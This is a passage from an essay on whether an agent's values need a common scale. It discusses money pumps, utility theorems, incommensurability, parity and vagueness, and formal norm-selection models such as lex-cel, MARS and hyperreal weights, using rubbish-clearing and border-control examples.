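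The simplest case involves circular preferences. An agent prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. It starts with X and pays a cent to swap it for Y, another for Z and a third to get X back. It now has what it started with, minus three cents, and would make the same trades again.

A similar argument applies to gaps in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone for whom a musical career and a legal career are incomparable. She gives up the musical career for a slightly worse version of the legal one, then gives that up for a musical career slightly worse than her first. Neither swap was for something worse than what she had, but she ends up worse off. It would then seem reasonable for her to pay a little to get the original career back. If she does, she has lost money and faces the same choices as before.

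This case is weaker than the circle. The agent with circular preferences wants every swap, while the musician merely has no objection to the first two and could refuse them. A program could block the second swap by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. But its choices would then depend on the past, so two agents with the same values and options might act differently. John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, doubts that an earlier choice between incommensurable options necessarily restricts a later one. In earlier work he held that people may change course if they repudiate their first decision, even if they end up worse off than they could have been.

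The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different defence. She thinks that when the reasons a person is given don't settle a choice, the person can create a new reason by committing to one option. A musician who has committed herself to music then has a reason to refuse the legal career. Broome replies that people sometimes choose without such a commitment, and Chang agrees.

Even if money pumps rule out gaps, they don't establish a common unit. The agent that puts civility first and breaks ties by timeliness has no gaps or circles, so neither series of trades works against it.

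### From preferences to numbers

The most ambitious argument for a common scale is a proof that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences behaves as if it were maximising a number. The proof starts from the preferences and does not assume a unit.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It assumes that an agent's preferences between gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is preferred. Every outcome can then be given a score such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. Suppose the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between "the rubbish is in the bin and the agent is five minutes late" and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome scores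 0.7, and nobody has to specify how many minutes a clean street is worth.

The score is cardinal, but it belongs to the whole outcome. A model that adds up separate scores for civility and timeliness needs this stronger form:

$$U(x) = \sum_{v} f_v(x_v)$$

Here $x_v$ is the amount of value $v$ in option $x$, and $f_v$ turns that amount into a contribution to the total. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which each contribution is a weight times an impact. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that such a score exists if at least three values matter, their amounts vary without gaps, and the preferences meet four conditions:

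- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers x to y, a small enough change to either doesn't reverse the preference.
- Independence between values: if two options have the same amount of some values, the shared amounts don't affect which option the agent prefers.

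The result is a strong argument for a common scale because none of these conditions refers to a unit. Someone who accepts comparability but rejects a common scale for three or more values has to reject one of the other conditions or deny that the amount of each value can vary continuously.

The theorem is less helpful to a designer choosing weights, because it derives numbers from a complete ranking of the options, and the designer usually needs the numbers to produce that ranking. It also doesn't separate importance from impact. Doubling civility's weight and halving all its impacts leaves every $f_v$ unchanged, so we can't tell from the preferences which description is right.

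### What fails without each condition

If completeness fails, no single score can represent the preferences, as the small-improvement argument will show.

If transitivity fails, the scores would have to satisfy $U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x)$, which is impossible. A designer who wants to avoid weights can cause this failure by accident, by making the agent prefer whichever action does better on most of its values. Suppose there are three actions and three values. The agent only needs to know how the actions rank on each value, where 3 is best.

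| Action | Civility | Timeliness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Action x beats y on civility and timeliness, y beats z on civility and privacy, and z beats x on timeliness and privacy. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though it ranks the actions consistently on each value.

Continuity fails under lexical priority. If civility takes priority over timeliness, the smallest gain in civility outweighs any loss of timeliness. When both values can take any level from 0 to 1, even a score for whole outcomes can't represent this ranking. For each level of civility, the punctual option must score higher than the late one, which leaves an interval between their two scores. The intervals for different levels of civility can't overlap, because an option with more civility must always score higher. Each interval contains a fraction,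 so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of civility, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are fewer.

The problem does not arise when each value has a limited number of levels. If civility and timeliness each take whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 × civility + timeliness gives civility strict priority, since one more point of civility outweighs all ten points of timeliness. Serramia and colleagues use the same idea in their weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

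Independence fails if the level of one value changes whether more of another is an improvement. It fails for Montes and Sierra's product of equality and fairness, because more equality lowers the product when fairness is negative. When both scores are positive, however, multiplying them gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Similarly, Zurek and Mokkas's formula $a + b - ab$ gives the same ranking as adding $-\log(1-a)$ and $-\log(1-b)$. A designer who replaces addition with one of these formulas therefore changes the functions $f_v$ but keeps a common scale.

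With only two values, the four conditions aren't quite enough. Suppose civility and timeliness each have levels 0, 1 and 2, and write (1, 0) for civility 1 and timeliness 0. An agent is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also between (2, 1) and (1, 2). If it has an additive score, then

$$f(1)+g(0)=f(0)+g(1), \qquad f(2)+g(1)=f(1)+g(2)$$

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives $f(2)+g(0)=f(0)+g(2)$, so the agent must be indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2). If it prefers one of them, its preferences can still be complete, transitive and continuous, but no additive score fits them. Since the rubbish example has exactly two values, a designer can't assume additivity there even if the agent can compare any two options.

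Maximising an expected sum also restricts how an agent can treat risk. Suppose one coin toss leads either to a clean street and a punctual agent or to a dirty street and a late agent. A second leads either to a clean street and a late agent or to a dirty street and a punctual agent. Both tosses offer a 50% chance of cleanliness and a 50% chance of punctuality, so an agent that maximises an expected sum must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants to avoid both going wrong would choose the second toss, and no weights can express that preference.

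### Many values and a single currency

The case against a common scale usually begins with pluralism, the view that there are several values and they don't reduce to one. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", in which he suggested that the conflict between different kinds of liberty might be a clash between absolute and incommensurable values.

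Philosophers have since drawn different conclusions from such clashes. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the ideas that go by the name "incommensurability" "a jumble". Bernard Williams distinguished four claims a pluralist might make. The weakest is that no single currency can measure all values. The second is that some conflicts of values can't be resolved by appealing to a further, independent value, and the third is that some can't be rationally resolved by appealing to any value. The strongest is that no conflict of values can be rationally resolved. A designer who refuses to add scores for civility and timeliness together is committed only to the weakest claim.

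Pluralism alone doesn't establish even that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that options can be comparable even when they serve different values, and the weighted sum is itself a model with several values. The Encyclopedia also stresses that every comparison is made in some respect. An act that serves equality and one that serves liberty may be incomparable overall, even though the second is clearly better for liberty. So an agent may be able to compare actions on each value but not overall.

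Conversely, having only one value doesn't guarantee a common scale. Derek Parfit considered two ordeals that differ greatly in the length and intensity of their pain. Although only pain was at stake, he thought there was no precise truth about whether, or by how much, one ordeal would be worse. An agent whose only value is avoiding pain would still have to weigh length against intensity. Similarly, the clean share of a street measures civility on one scale only because it counts pieces of litter and ignores everything else.

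Some people infer incommensurability from regret. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying with his mother, and whichever he chose, what he gained couldn't replace what he lost. James Griffin thought the inference was mistaken, because this can also be true of options that are easy to rank. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla and chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. A weighted sum is compatible with this kind of regret, although the total doesn't record it. If the agent is supposed to apologise for being late or make up for it afterwards, the designer would have to keep the separate impacts on each value.

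### Friendships that are not for sale

Joseph Raz argues that putting some things on a common scale would destroy them. In his example, most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this by saying that companionship partly consists in refusing to measure it against money. A person who would set a price can still lead a fulfilling life, but isn't capable of that kind of relationship.

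Giving companionship a very large weight doesn't capture Raz's view. If a companion robot gives loyalty a weight of 1,000 and each dollar a weight of 1, it will betray its owner for anything over $1,000 per unit of loyalty, and a larger weight only raises that price. Giving loyalty lexical priority means that no amount of money would be enough, but it ranks companionship above money, and Raz rejects that ranking. If it were correct, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and he doesn't think they are.

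A norm fits Raz's view better than a weight does. If the robot has a rule against accepting payment for disloyalty, it rejects the offer without comparing values. Social conventions such as marriage play a similar role in Raz's account. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which conventions a person takes part in. That may be an advantage for a designer, since a companion robot and a share-trading robot could have different rules.

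Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that comparing the overall worth of two goods is often pointless. She thinks it would be foolish to rank all works of art by aesthetic value, and that nobody needs to compare the overall value of a mother and a friend to work out what they owe each. On her view, such a comparison has no truth value if it serves no practical purpose. Chang replies that people sometimes do have to make these comparisons. A museum with money for one painting has to rank the two it has been offered, and an agent that must act before a deadline is in the same position.

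### Values that no amount of another can match

Griffin described two ways one value can outrank another without any gap in the ranking. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. In a weaker case, which he called discontinuity, enough of one value is worth more than any amount of the other, but a smaller amount may not be.

Neither case is an objection to comparability, because the agent can always say which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that neither rules out cardinal measurement. Discontinuity is even compatible with an additive score, as long as one value has diminishing returns. Suppose preventing an injury is worth 1 and saving $t$ minutes is worth

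$$1 - 2^{-t/10}$$

Saving ten minutes is worth 0.5, saving twenty is worth 0.75, and no amount of time saved is worth 1. An agent with this score would never accept an injury that is certain to happen to save time, even though it measures both in the same unit.

The protection is fragile. If the agent scores each person separately and adds the results, saving two people twenty minutes each scores 1.5, which outweighs the injury. The protection is also weak when injury is only a small risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injury has an expected penalty of 0.001, which is less than the score for saving a single second.

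Strict trumping doesn't have these weaknesses, but it can leave an agent waiting indefinitely behind a parked car, like a driver in Bench-Capon and Modgil's model who ranks safety first. A designer must decide how much priority safety should have, whether or not values share a common unit. Some later models keep strict priority inside a sum by using hyperreal weights.

### The small-improvement argument

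Raz also gives an argument against comparability itself. It concerns someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang later named it the small-improvement argument, and versions of it go back at least to the 1950s. In Chang's version, the improvement is a salary rise of ten dollars:

1. The clarinettist's career is neither better nor worse than the lawyer's.
2. The clarinettist's career with ten dollars more is better than the same career without it.
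3. The clarinettist's career with ten dollars more is still not better than the lawyer's.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra ten dollars would make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's. By step 3 it doesn't, so they aren't equally good.
5. The original careers are therefore neither better, worse nor equally good.

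No single score can reproduce this pattern. Let $C$, $C^+$ and $L$ be the clarinettist's career, the improved version and the lawyer's career, and suppose that one option is better than another exactly when its score $u$ is higher:

$$\text{Step 1 gives } u(C) = u(L), \text{ and step 2 gives } u(C^+) > u(C).$$
$$\text{Hence } u(C^+) > u(L), \text{ so } C^+ \text{ is better than } L, \text{ which contradicts step 3.}$$

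The proof applies however the model computes the score, whether by weighted sums, products or squared shortfalls, because each method produces one real number.

A designer can avoid the problem for one improvement, but not for two, by adding a tolerance, so that one option counts as better only if its score is higher by more than some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and a second improvement makes $C^{++}$ better than $C^+$. Each improvement must raise the score by more than 1, so $C^{++}$ scores more than 2 above $C$. Since $C$ is not worse than $L$, it scores at most 1 below $L$. $C^{++}$ therefore scores more than 1 above $L$ and counts as better than $L$. But twenty dollars surely don't settle the choice of career if ten dollars don't.

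The argument is a much deeper objection to weighted sums than Griffin's cases are, because its conclusion is incompatible with completeness. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also concludes that if neither of two items is better and they aren't equally good, not even ordinal numbers can represent how they are related. So whether agent models should give up single scores depends largely on whether steps 1 and 3 are true.

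### Ignorance of the true ranking

Perhaps one career is better and nobody knows which. Step 1 would then be false, and the argument would show only that people's knowledge is limited. This reply is natural in everyday cases, since nobody can foresee how two careers will turn out.

It fits some other cases less well. Andersson and Herlitz say that studying the alternatives or asking experts wouldn't settle whether a patriotic duty outweighs a duty to one's mother. Someone could know all the facts about both and still hesitate.

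If the reply is right, an agent can treat the ranking like any other unknown fact. For example, it might assign a 50% probability to civility having twice the weight of timeliness, and 50% to the reverse. It can then choose the action with the highest expected total, provided that the scores under the two hypotheses are on the same scale. Not knowing the ranking would therefore not rule out a common scale, but the designer would also have to supply probabilities for the weights.

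### Vagueness

Broome thinks the problem is that the word "better" is vague, like "bald" or "red". A reddish orange may be neither clearly redder than a certain purple nor clearly less red, and inspecting the colours further would not settle the matter. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

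An invented example shows how this answers the small-improvement argument. The lawyer earns $90,000 a year and the clarinettist $50,000, and the pleasure of playing music for a living is worth between $30,000 and $50,000 a year. Each figure in that range is a sharpening.

| Worth of playing music | Clarinettist's total | Clarinettist's total with $10 more | Which step is false |
|---|---|---|---|
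| $35,000 | $85,000 | $85,010 | Step 1, because law is better |
| $40,000 | $90,000 | $90,010 | Step 3, because the rise makes music better |
| $45,000 | $95,000 | $95,010 | Step 1, because music is better |

Every sharpening makes at least one step false, so the argument definitely fails. But neither step 1 nor step 3 is false on every sharpening, which explains why each seems acceptable on its own.

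Every sharpening in the table has a common unit, and only the exchange rate is vague. But Broome's reply doesn't require a unit, and it would work equally well if each sharpening were a complete ranking based on some order of priority. In either case, a designer who picks one exact weighting claims more precision than the values have. A designer can instead keep a set of weightings, as some later models do.

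Broome first defended this view with his collapsing principle, which holds that if x is definitely not better than y, and it is unclear whether y is better than x, then y is definitely better. This would rule out cases in which one option is definitely not better than, worse than or equal to another. Luke Elson found a counterexample. On holiday he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size doesn't otherwise matter to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, comparing France with China implies that France is definitely not large.

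Broome now accepts that the principle isn't always true, although he considers Elson's example highly contrived. Broome's view isn't refuted if the principle fails. Elson defends the view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, while *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that allows both vagueness and genuine incommensurability.

Broome's main argument is now that vagueness explains a puzzle about Sartre's student. On the first day the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On the second day only a more dangerous route is left, and he takes it. He could have taken the safer route, so his two choices together seem mistaken. Yet if staying is incomparable with both journeys, he did not choose a worse option on either day.

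If "better" is vague, every way of making the word precise makes one of the two choices a mistake. Either the safe journey was better than staying, and he should have left on the first day, or it wasn't, and staying was better than the dangerous journey. So he definitely made a mistake, though there may be no answer to which choice it was. Vagueness also makes the dangerous journey a weaker rival to staying than the safe one was, because it is better than staying under fewer of these precise meanings. If staying were definitely neither better nor worse than either journey, the two choices would look exactly alike.

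An agent can use this reasoning to check its plans. If no single sharpening supports every step of a plan, the plan contains a mistake, even when each step is permissible on some sharpening.

### Parity

Chang (1997), by contrast, denies in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that any two bearers of value are incomparable, but accepts that one may be neither better nor worse than the other, nor equally good. She later argued that a fourth relation, being on a par, holds in such cases. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal. Chang counts items on a par as comparable, which is a broader use of the term than is usual in agent models.

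Chang supports this by imagining a chain of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. It starts with Michelangelo and ends with a sculptor so poor that Mozart is clearly more creative, which makes that sculptor comparable with Mozart. Chang assumes that a small difference of a single kind can't turn comparable items into incomparable ones, so the next sculptor up is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo.

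The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually does. A defender of incomparability can therefore say that the small steps add up to a change somewhere along the chain, even if nobody can identify where.

Chang and Broome also disagree about what a hard case is like. Chang says that people may settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but that a real question remains about which career to choose. This could be a reason for an agent to ask its user about a hard case instead of choosing at random.

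A single score can't represent parity either. If the clarinettist's and lawyer's careers are on a par, and remain so after the ten-dollar rise, they fit the pattern that the proof rules out. So Chang defends comparability in her broad sense but gives up the common unit.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity is easier to put into a program. It is based on the preferences that a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if people are required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may prefer either. A program with a list of reasonable rankings can check whether they all favour one option or disagree.

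Options on a par cause difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. In a problem from Caspar Hare, an agent chooses between two gambles on a coin toss. Suppose music and law are on a par, and a ten-dollar bonus doesn't change that.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Music with the bonus | Law with the bonus |
| Y | Law | Music |

X and Y each give an even chance of music or law, depending on a coin toss, but X adds a guaranteed ten dollars. Hare argues that the agent should take X. A program that scores both gambles with every admissible exchange rate would also choose X, because its expected total is ten dollars higher at every rate. A program that compares the outcomes separately for heads and tails would have no basis for choosing X, because its outcome is not better than Y's however the coin lands.

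### Comparability as a rule of language

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that the logic of words such as "better", "healthier" and "more" rules out incomparability. Their principle applies only to things the word in question fits, so it doesn't imply that the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two are comparable in height.

Part of their evidence is that everyone infers without hesitation from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If papers could be incomparable, this inference would be a mistake, since Taylor's paper might be neither as good as Kyle's nor worse. The inference seems equally safe with other adjectives, even invented ones.

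Another argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose a series of clarinettists' careers differ only in salary, each paying ten dollars more than the one before. The first isn't a good career and the last is, so at some point a career that isn't good is followed by one that is. According to the small-improvement argument, some lawyer's career should be incomparable with both. But if the lawyer's career is good, it is better than the clarinettist's career that isn't, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the clarinettist's career that is, so it is comparable with one of them either way.

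A defender of incomparability could reply that incomparability disappears at the boundary between good and not good. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, because the two kinds of career are just as hard to weigh against each other there as anywhere else. The same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so the defender would need many such boundaries.

Dorr and colleagues attribute the appeal of the small-improvement argument to vagueness, as Broome does, but without using the collapsing principle. People say a man is "not bald, but not not bald" when they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Someone who says that neither career is better may likewise mean only that neither is definitely better. They also suspect the argument proves too much. When the chair of a hiring committee says two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to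 object that one more teaching job would then have made one of them better.

Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from the principle about good things and defend the possibility of incomparability. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from comparability. They acknowledge that opponents may take these as more reasons to reject comparability, but argue that the conclusions are less implausible than they seem.

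A designer of agents can accept the linguistic argument without adopting a common scale, because strict priority for civility also satisfies comparability. The designer can also give an agent a relation that leaves some pairs of actions unranked. Dorr and colleagues allow that logicians may use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", even though in many pairs of statements neither entails the other. They allow this because it is a technical use, not the ordinary comparative. A program could similarly rank one action above another only when every admissible set of weights does.

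## Models that loosen or drop the common scale, 2020 to 2022

In the border-control model of 2017, three norms for safety could outscore one norm for free movement, even in a society that ranked free movement first. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) proposes a method that prevents this. The designer ranks the values, with ties if necessary, and states whether each norm promotes each value, but not how far. The method leaves out these degrees because they are hard to determine and because turning qualitative judgements into numbers invites errors and biases.

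### From ranked values to ranked sets of norms

For each norm, the method lists how many values the norm promotes at each rank, starting from the top. The first rank at which two norms' counts differ determines which norm is better. This comparison adapts lex-cel, a procedure from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences.

Norms with identical lists form a class. For each set of norms, the method counts the members from each class. It then ranks the sets by these counts in the same dictionary order, starting with the best class, and selects the highest-ranked set that contains no conflicts or redundancy.

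Serramia and colleagues apply this to the airport border, now with seven candidate norms. Free crossing promotes free movement and conflicts with the other six, which promote safety. Three of these require travellers to show an identity card, show a passport or pass a security check. The other three require a customs form, one from everyone, one from foreigners and one from locals. If free movement ranks first, free crossing has the list (1, 0) and every other norm has (0, 1). The set containing only free crossing also has the list (1, 0), while a passport, a security check and a form together have (0, 3), so free crossing wins.

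If safety ranks first, or the two values tie, the paper reports two equally good sets. Both include the security check and the form for everyone, and one adds the identity card while the other adds the passport. But under the paper's definitions, a form for foreigners only, or for locals only, counts as much as a form for everyone, so six sets actually tie. The method therefore has no basis for preferring to check everyone rather than only foreigners.

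It leaves a similar tie in the rubbish example. If civility ranks above timeliness, the duty to clean up what blocks the way and the duty to clean up everything in sight both promote civility, so they are equally good. The delays they cause don't count, because this version records only what a norm promotes. For the same reason, adopting no norm is always the worst choice. Serramia Amoros later extends the method to labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion. Serramia and colleagues describe the principle for demotion as the reverse of the one for promotion, so the more important the values a norm demotes, the lower the norm ranks.

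### What the dictionary order costs

The method prevents many mediocre norms from outweighing one excellent norm, as they can in a sum. Serramia Amoros calls this principle "rewarding excellence" and generalises the method to choices such as which students to admit or which researchers should receive a prize. Serramia Amoros acknowledges in the thesis that the principle doesn't suit every choice. Someone hiring a team might care more about avoiding incompetence, and researchers disagree about when good performance on one criterion should make up for bad performance on another.

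The principle can also lead to an extreme choice that strict priority between values would not. Suppose a town ranks safety above comfort, and its budget covers either one rule that promotes both or ten rules that promote only safety. The single rule has the list (1, 1) and each of the ten has (1, 0), so the single rule forms a better class. Any set that contains it beats any set that doesn't, so the town adopts one safety rule instead of ten because that one also adds a little comfort. If the town compared the number of safety rules first, it would adopt the ten.

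Ranking every set is slow, because seven norms already form 128 sets and each further norm doubles the number. Serramia and colleagues avoid this by giving weights to the norms. If $m_j$ is the number of norms in class $j$, and class 1 is the best, a norm in class $i$ has this weight:

$$w_i = 1 + \sum_{j>i} m_j\, w_j$$

In the airport example, when free movement ranks first, free crossing has a weight of 7 and each of the other norms has a weight of 1. Serramia and colleagues prove that the eligible set with the highest total also ranks highest in the dictionary order, so standard optimisation software can find it.

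The calculation thus uses a weighted sum again, but its weights represent only an order. If the airport added another candidate safety norm, free crossing would get a weight of 8, even though nobody valued free movement more than before. The weights also grow quickly. With ten classes of 100 norms each, a norm in the top class has a weight of 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. Standard computer arithmetic can't represent every whole number beyond about 9 × 10¹⁵, so the program could fail to count norms in the lowest class.

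### Values in layers

Ranking every value strictly above the next is often too rigid. Someone may think that two people's lives count equally but that both matter more than property. The Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS) lets a designer express this. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, describes it as a tool for finding the ethically preferred action under a given moral outlook.

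The designer begins with a list of values and a finite list of actions, of which the agent can perform only one. In MARS, "value" is a broad term that can include consequences, intentions, duties or virtues. The designer then sorts the values into layers, called strata, and gives each action an impact of 1, 0 or −1 on each value. Badea notes that an impact could also be any number from −1 to 1.

The designer's last choice is an evaluation model, which is the rule for comparing actions. In the additive model, action $a$ is better than action $b$ if, in the highest stratum $S_k$ where their totals differ,

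$$\sum_{v\in S_k} i_v(a) > \sum_{v\in S_k} i_v(b)$$

Here $i_v(a)$ is the impact of action $a$ on value $v$. A weighted version multiplies each impact by a weight before adding them. Values in the same stratum therefore share a common scale, but no total in a lower stratum can outweigh a difference in a higher one.

Badea illustrates this with Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin. Taking the insulin has impacts on three values: 1 on Hal's life, −1 on Carla's life and −1 on property. Leaving it has the opposite impacts.

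| Hal's outlook | Stratum | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Hal's life | 1 | −1 |
| | Carla's life | −1 | 1 |
| | Property | −1 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | Both lives | 0 | 0 |
| | Property | −1 | 1 |

Selfish Hal takes the insulin because taking it scores higher in the top stratum. Egalitarian Hal leaves it, because the two lives cancel out there and property breaks the tie. If egalitarian Hal also had the option of taking the insulin and replacing it in time for Carla, he would choose that, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's impartial audience does, because it would promote both lives and score 2 in the top stratum.

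Property decides egalitarian Hal's case only because the top stratum is exactly tied. Suppose Carla might have a spare dose, so the designer scores taking the insulin at −0.99 for her life and leaving it at 0.99. Taking it then totals 0.01 in the top stratum and leaving it totals −0.01, so Hal takes the insulin however badly this violates property rights. Exact ties are rare when impacts are finely graded, so the lower strata almost never matter. Restricting impacts to 1, 0 and −1 makes ties common, but then a slight risk to a life counts the same as certain death.

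Badea says that strata help when the designer isn't sure how to rank the values. But the additive model doesn't represent uncertainty, since it treats a full gain for one value as equal to a full gain for any other in the same stratum. It also ranks one of any two actions above the other unless they tie, and MARS returns several actions only when they tie in every stratum.

Other evaluation models give different verdicts. In the additive model, an action that promotes two values and demotes a third in the same stratum ranks above an action with no impact, but below it in a model that minimises demotions. Badea considers this flexibility a strength and reports that MARS reproduced the results of several earlier systems, given a suitable evaluation model. A designer can use MARS to find which moral outlook leads to a desired verdict. But if a designer can choose the evaluation model to fit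 the result, the result is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Weights beyond every finite number

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment*, use infinitely large weights to keep strict priority inside a single sum. They extend the theory of grading to model how values can trade off with each other and with the agent's own goals. In a typical grading problem, several judges give each option a grade from an ordered list, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", and a rule combines their grades into one.

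Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number if it is added to itself enough times. In an ordinary weighted sum, enough saved minutes can therefore outweigh any injury. The hyperreal numbers include all ordinary numbers and also numbers such as ω, which is larger than 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and every other finite sum of 1s.

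Suppose each injury counts −ω and each saved minute counts 1. A plan that saves a million minutes but causes one injury scores 1,000,000 − ω, which is below zero. If two plans cause the same number of injuries, the one that saves more minutes scores higher. Two injuries are also worse than one, because −2ω is less than −ω. The ordinary symbol ∞ wouldn't capture this difference, since twice ∞ is still ∞. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) recommends the same approach to infinite value in general, and interprets most claims of infinite value to mean only that the value exceeds every finite level.

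Szabo and colleagues chose hyperreal numbers because of the transfer principle, by which the usual rules of arithmetic and order carry over from ordinary numbers. A program can therefore add and compare hyperreal scores in the usual way. In the rubbish example, with a weight of ω for civility and 1 for timeliness, the scores are:

| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Agents must clean up everything in sight | 0.5ω − 1 |
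| Agents must clean up what blocks their way | 0.4ω − 0.5 |
| No norm | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | 1 − ω |

The table lists the choices from best to worst. The duty to clean up everything ranks first by a margin of 0.1ω − 0.5, which is larger than any finite number. It would still rank first if its advantage in civility were a billionth instead of 0.1.

The weighted version of MARS gives the same results if values in the lowest stratum have finite weights, those in the next have finite multiples of ω, those in the stratum above that have finite multiples of ω², and so on. Hyperreal scores can also give civility strict priority over timeliness when both vary continuously, using the score ω × civility + timeliness. The argument from Cantor's proof shows that no score using ordinary numbers can do this.

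With these weights, no finite number of minutes outweighs an injury, which answers the objection that some values shouldn't be traded off against others. But the agent still has a complete ranking of options, because two hyperreal scores are either equal or one is larger. Szabo and colleagues require only a partial order over values, which may leave some values unranked against each other, but once each value has a definite weight, the sum ranks every pair of options. The small-improvement argument therefore applies to hyperreal scores as it does to ordinary ones. The weights also don't capture Raz's view of companionship, since he denies that companionship ranks above money.

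The infinite weight also makes small risks decisive. A one-in-a-million chance of an injury has an expected penalty of 0.000001ω, which is still larger than any finite benefit. The designer could give risks below some threshold a finite weight, but then a tiny increase in risk at the threshold would make the weight infinite.

*The Archimedean trap* (2020) describes a practical problem with giving learning programs hyperreal rewards. One way to construct the hyperreal numbers is to treat endless sequences of ordinary numbers as single numbers, so that ω might be the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. The construction uses a free ultrafilter to decide which of two sequences is larger. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can specify one concretely. According to the paper, this severely limits the practical use of such rewards and may ruin it completely. The rubbish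 example avoids the problem because a program can store 0.5ω − 1 as the pair (0.5, −1) and compare pairs in dictionary order, though it then no longer needs hyperreal numbers.

### Many weightings at once

A designer who doesn't know the right weights can keep every plausible weighting. One option then beats another only if it scores higher under all of them. This is a computational version of Broome's view that "better" has many admissible sharpenings. Keeping several weightings can also reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

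If the designer knows only that civility matters more than timeliness, the set contains every civility weight above 1, with timeliness fixed at 1. Testing infinitely many weights is unnecessary. Suppose there are $n$ values, ranked from first to last, and let $d_i$ be one option's impact on value $i$ minus the other's. Let $D_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ differences. Then the difference between the two scores is

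$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, D_k, \qquad w_{n+1}=0$$

Every bracket on the right is positive, because a higher value has a larger weight. The first option therefore beats the second under every weighting exactly when none of the sums $D_k$ is negative and at least one is positive. In practice, the program adds up each option's impacts from the most important value downwards and compares the running totals. With the impacts from Serramia and colleagues, these are:

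| Choice | Civility | Civility plus timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0 | 0 |
| Agents must clean up what blocks their way | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Agents must clean up everything in sight | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 0 |

Adopting no norm beats permitting kicking, because it is better in the first column and equal in the second. In any pair of the other three choices, the one that is better in the first column is worse in the second, so neither beats the other, and the ranking of values excludes only permitting kicking.

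Even that depends on the society having the option to adopt no norm. At a civility weight of 1.05, permitting kicking scores −0.05 and the duty to clean up what blocks the way scores −0.08. If the society had to adopt one of the three norms, the set of weights would exclude none of them.

The designer can reduce the number of undecided cases by setting a range for a weight instead of an exact value. For example, if civility is between two and four times as important as timeliness, the duty to clean up what blocks the way beats all the alternatives. With a wider range, several options may remain unbeaten.

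An agent then needs a further rule for choosing. One possibility is Sen's maximization, which permits every unbeaten option, so the society may adopt either duty or no norm. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (2026) uses a similar rule from the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which options compete in pairs. It also distinguishes a reason's power to justify an action from its power to require one. An agent that chooses at random among unbeaten options could still end up worse off after a series of choices, like the musician who switches careers twice.

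Using a set of weightings answers the objection that any single weighting implies too much precision. But each weighting in the set still fixes a rate of exchange between civility and timeliness, so someone who thinks no such rate exists would still object.

### An option that is never best

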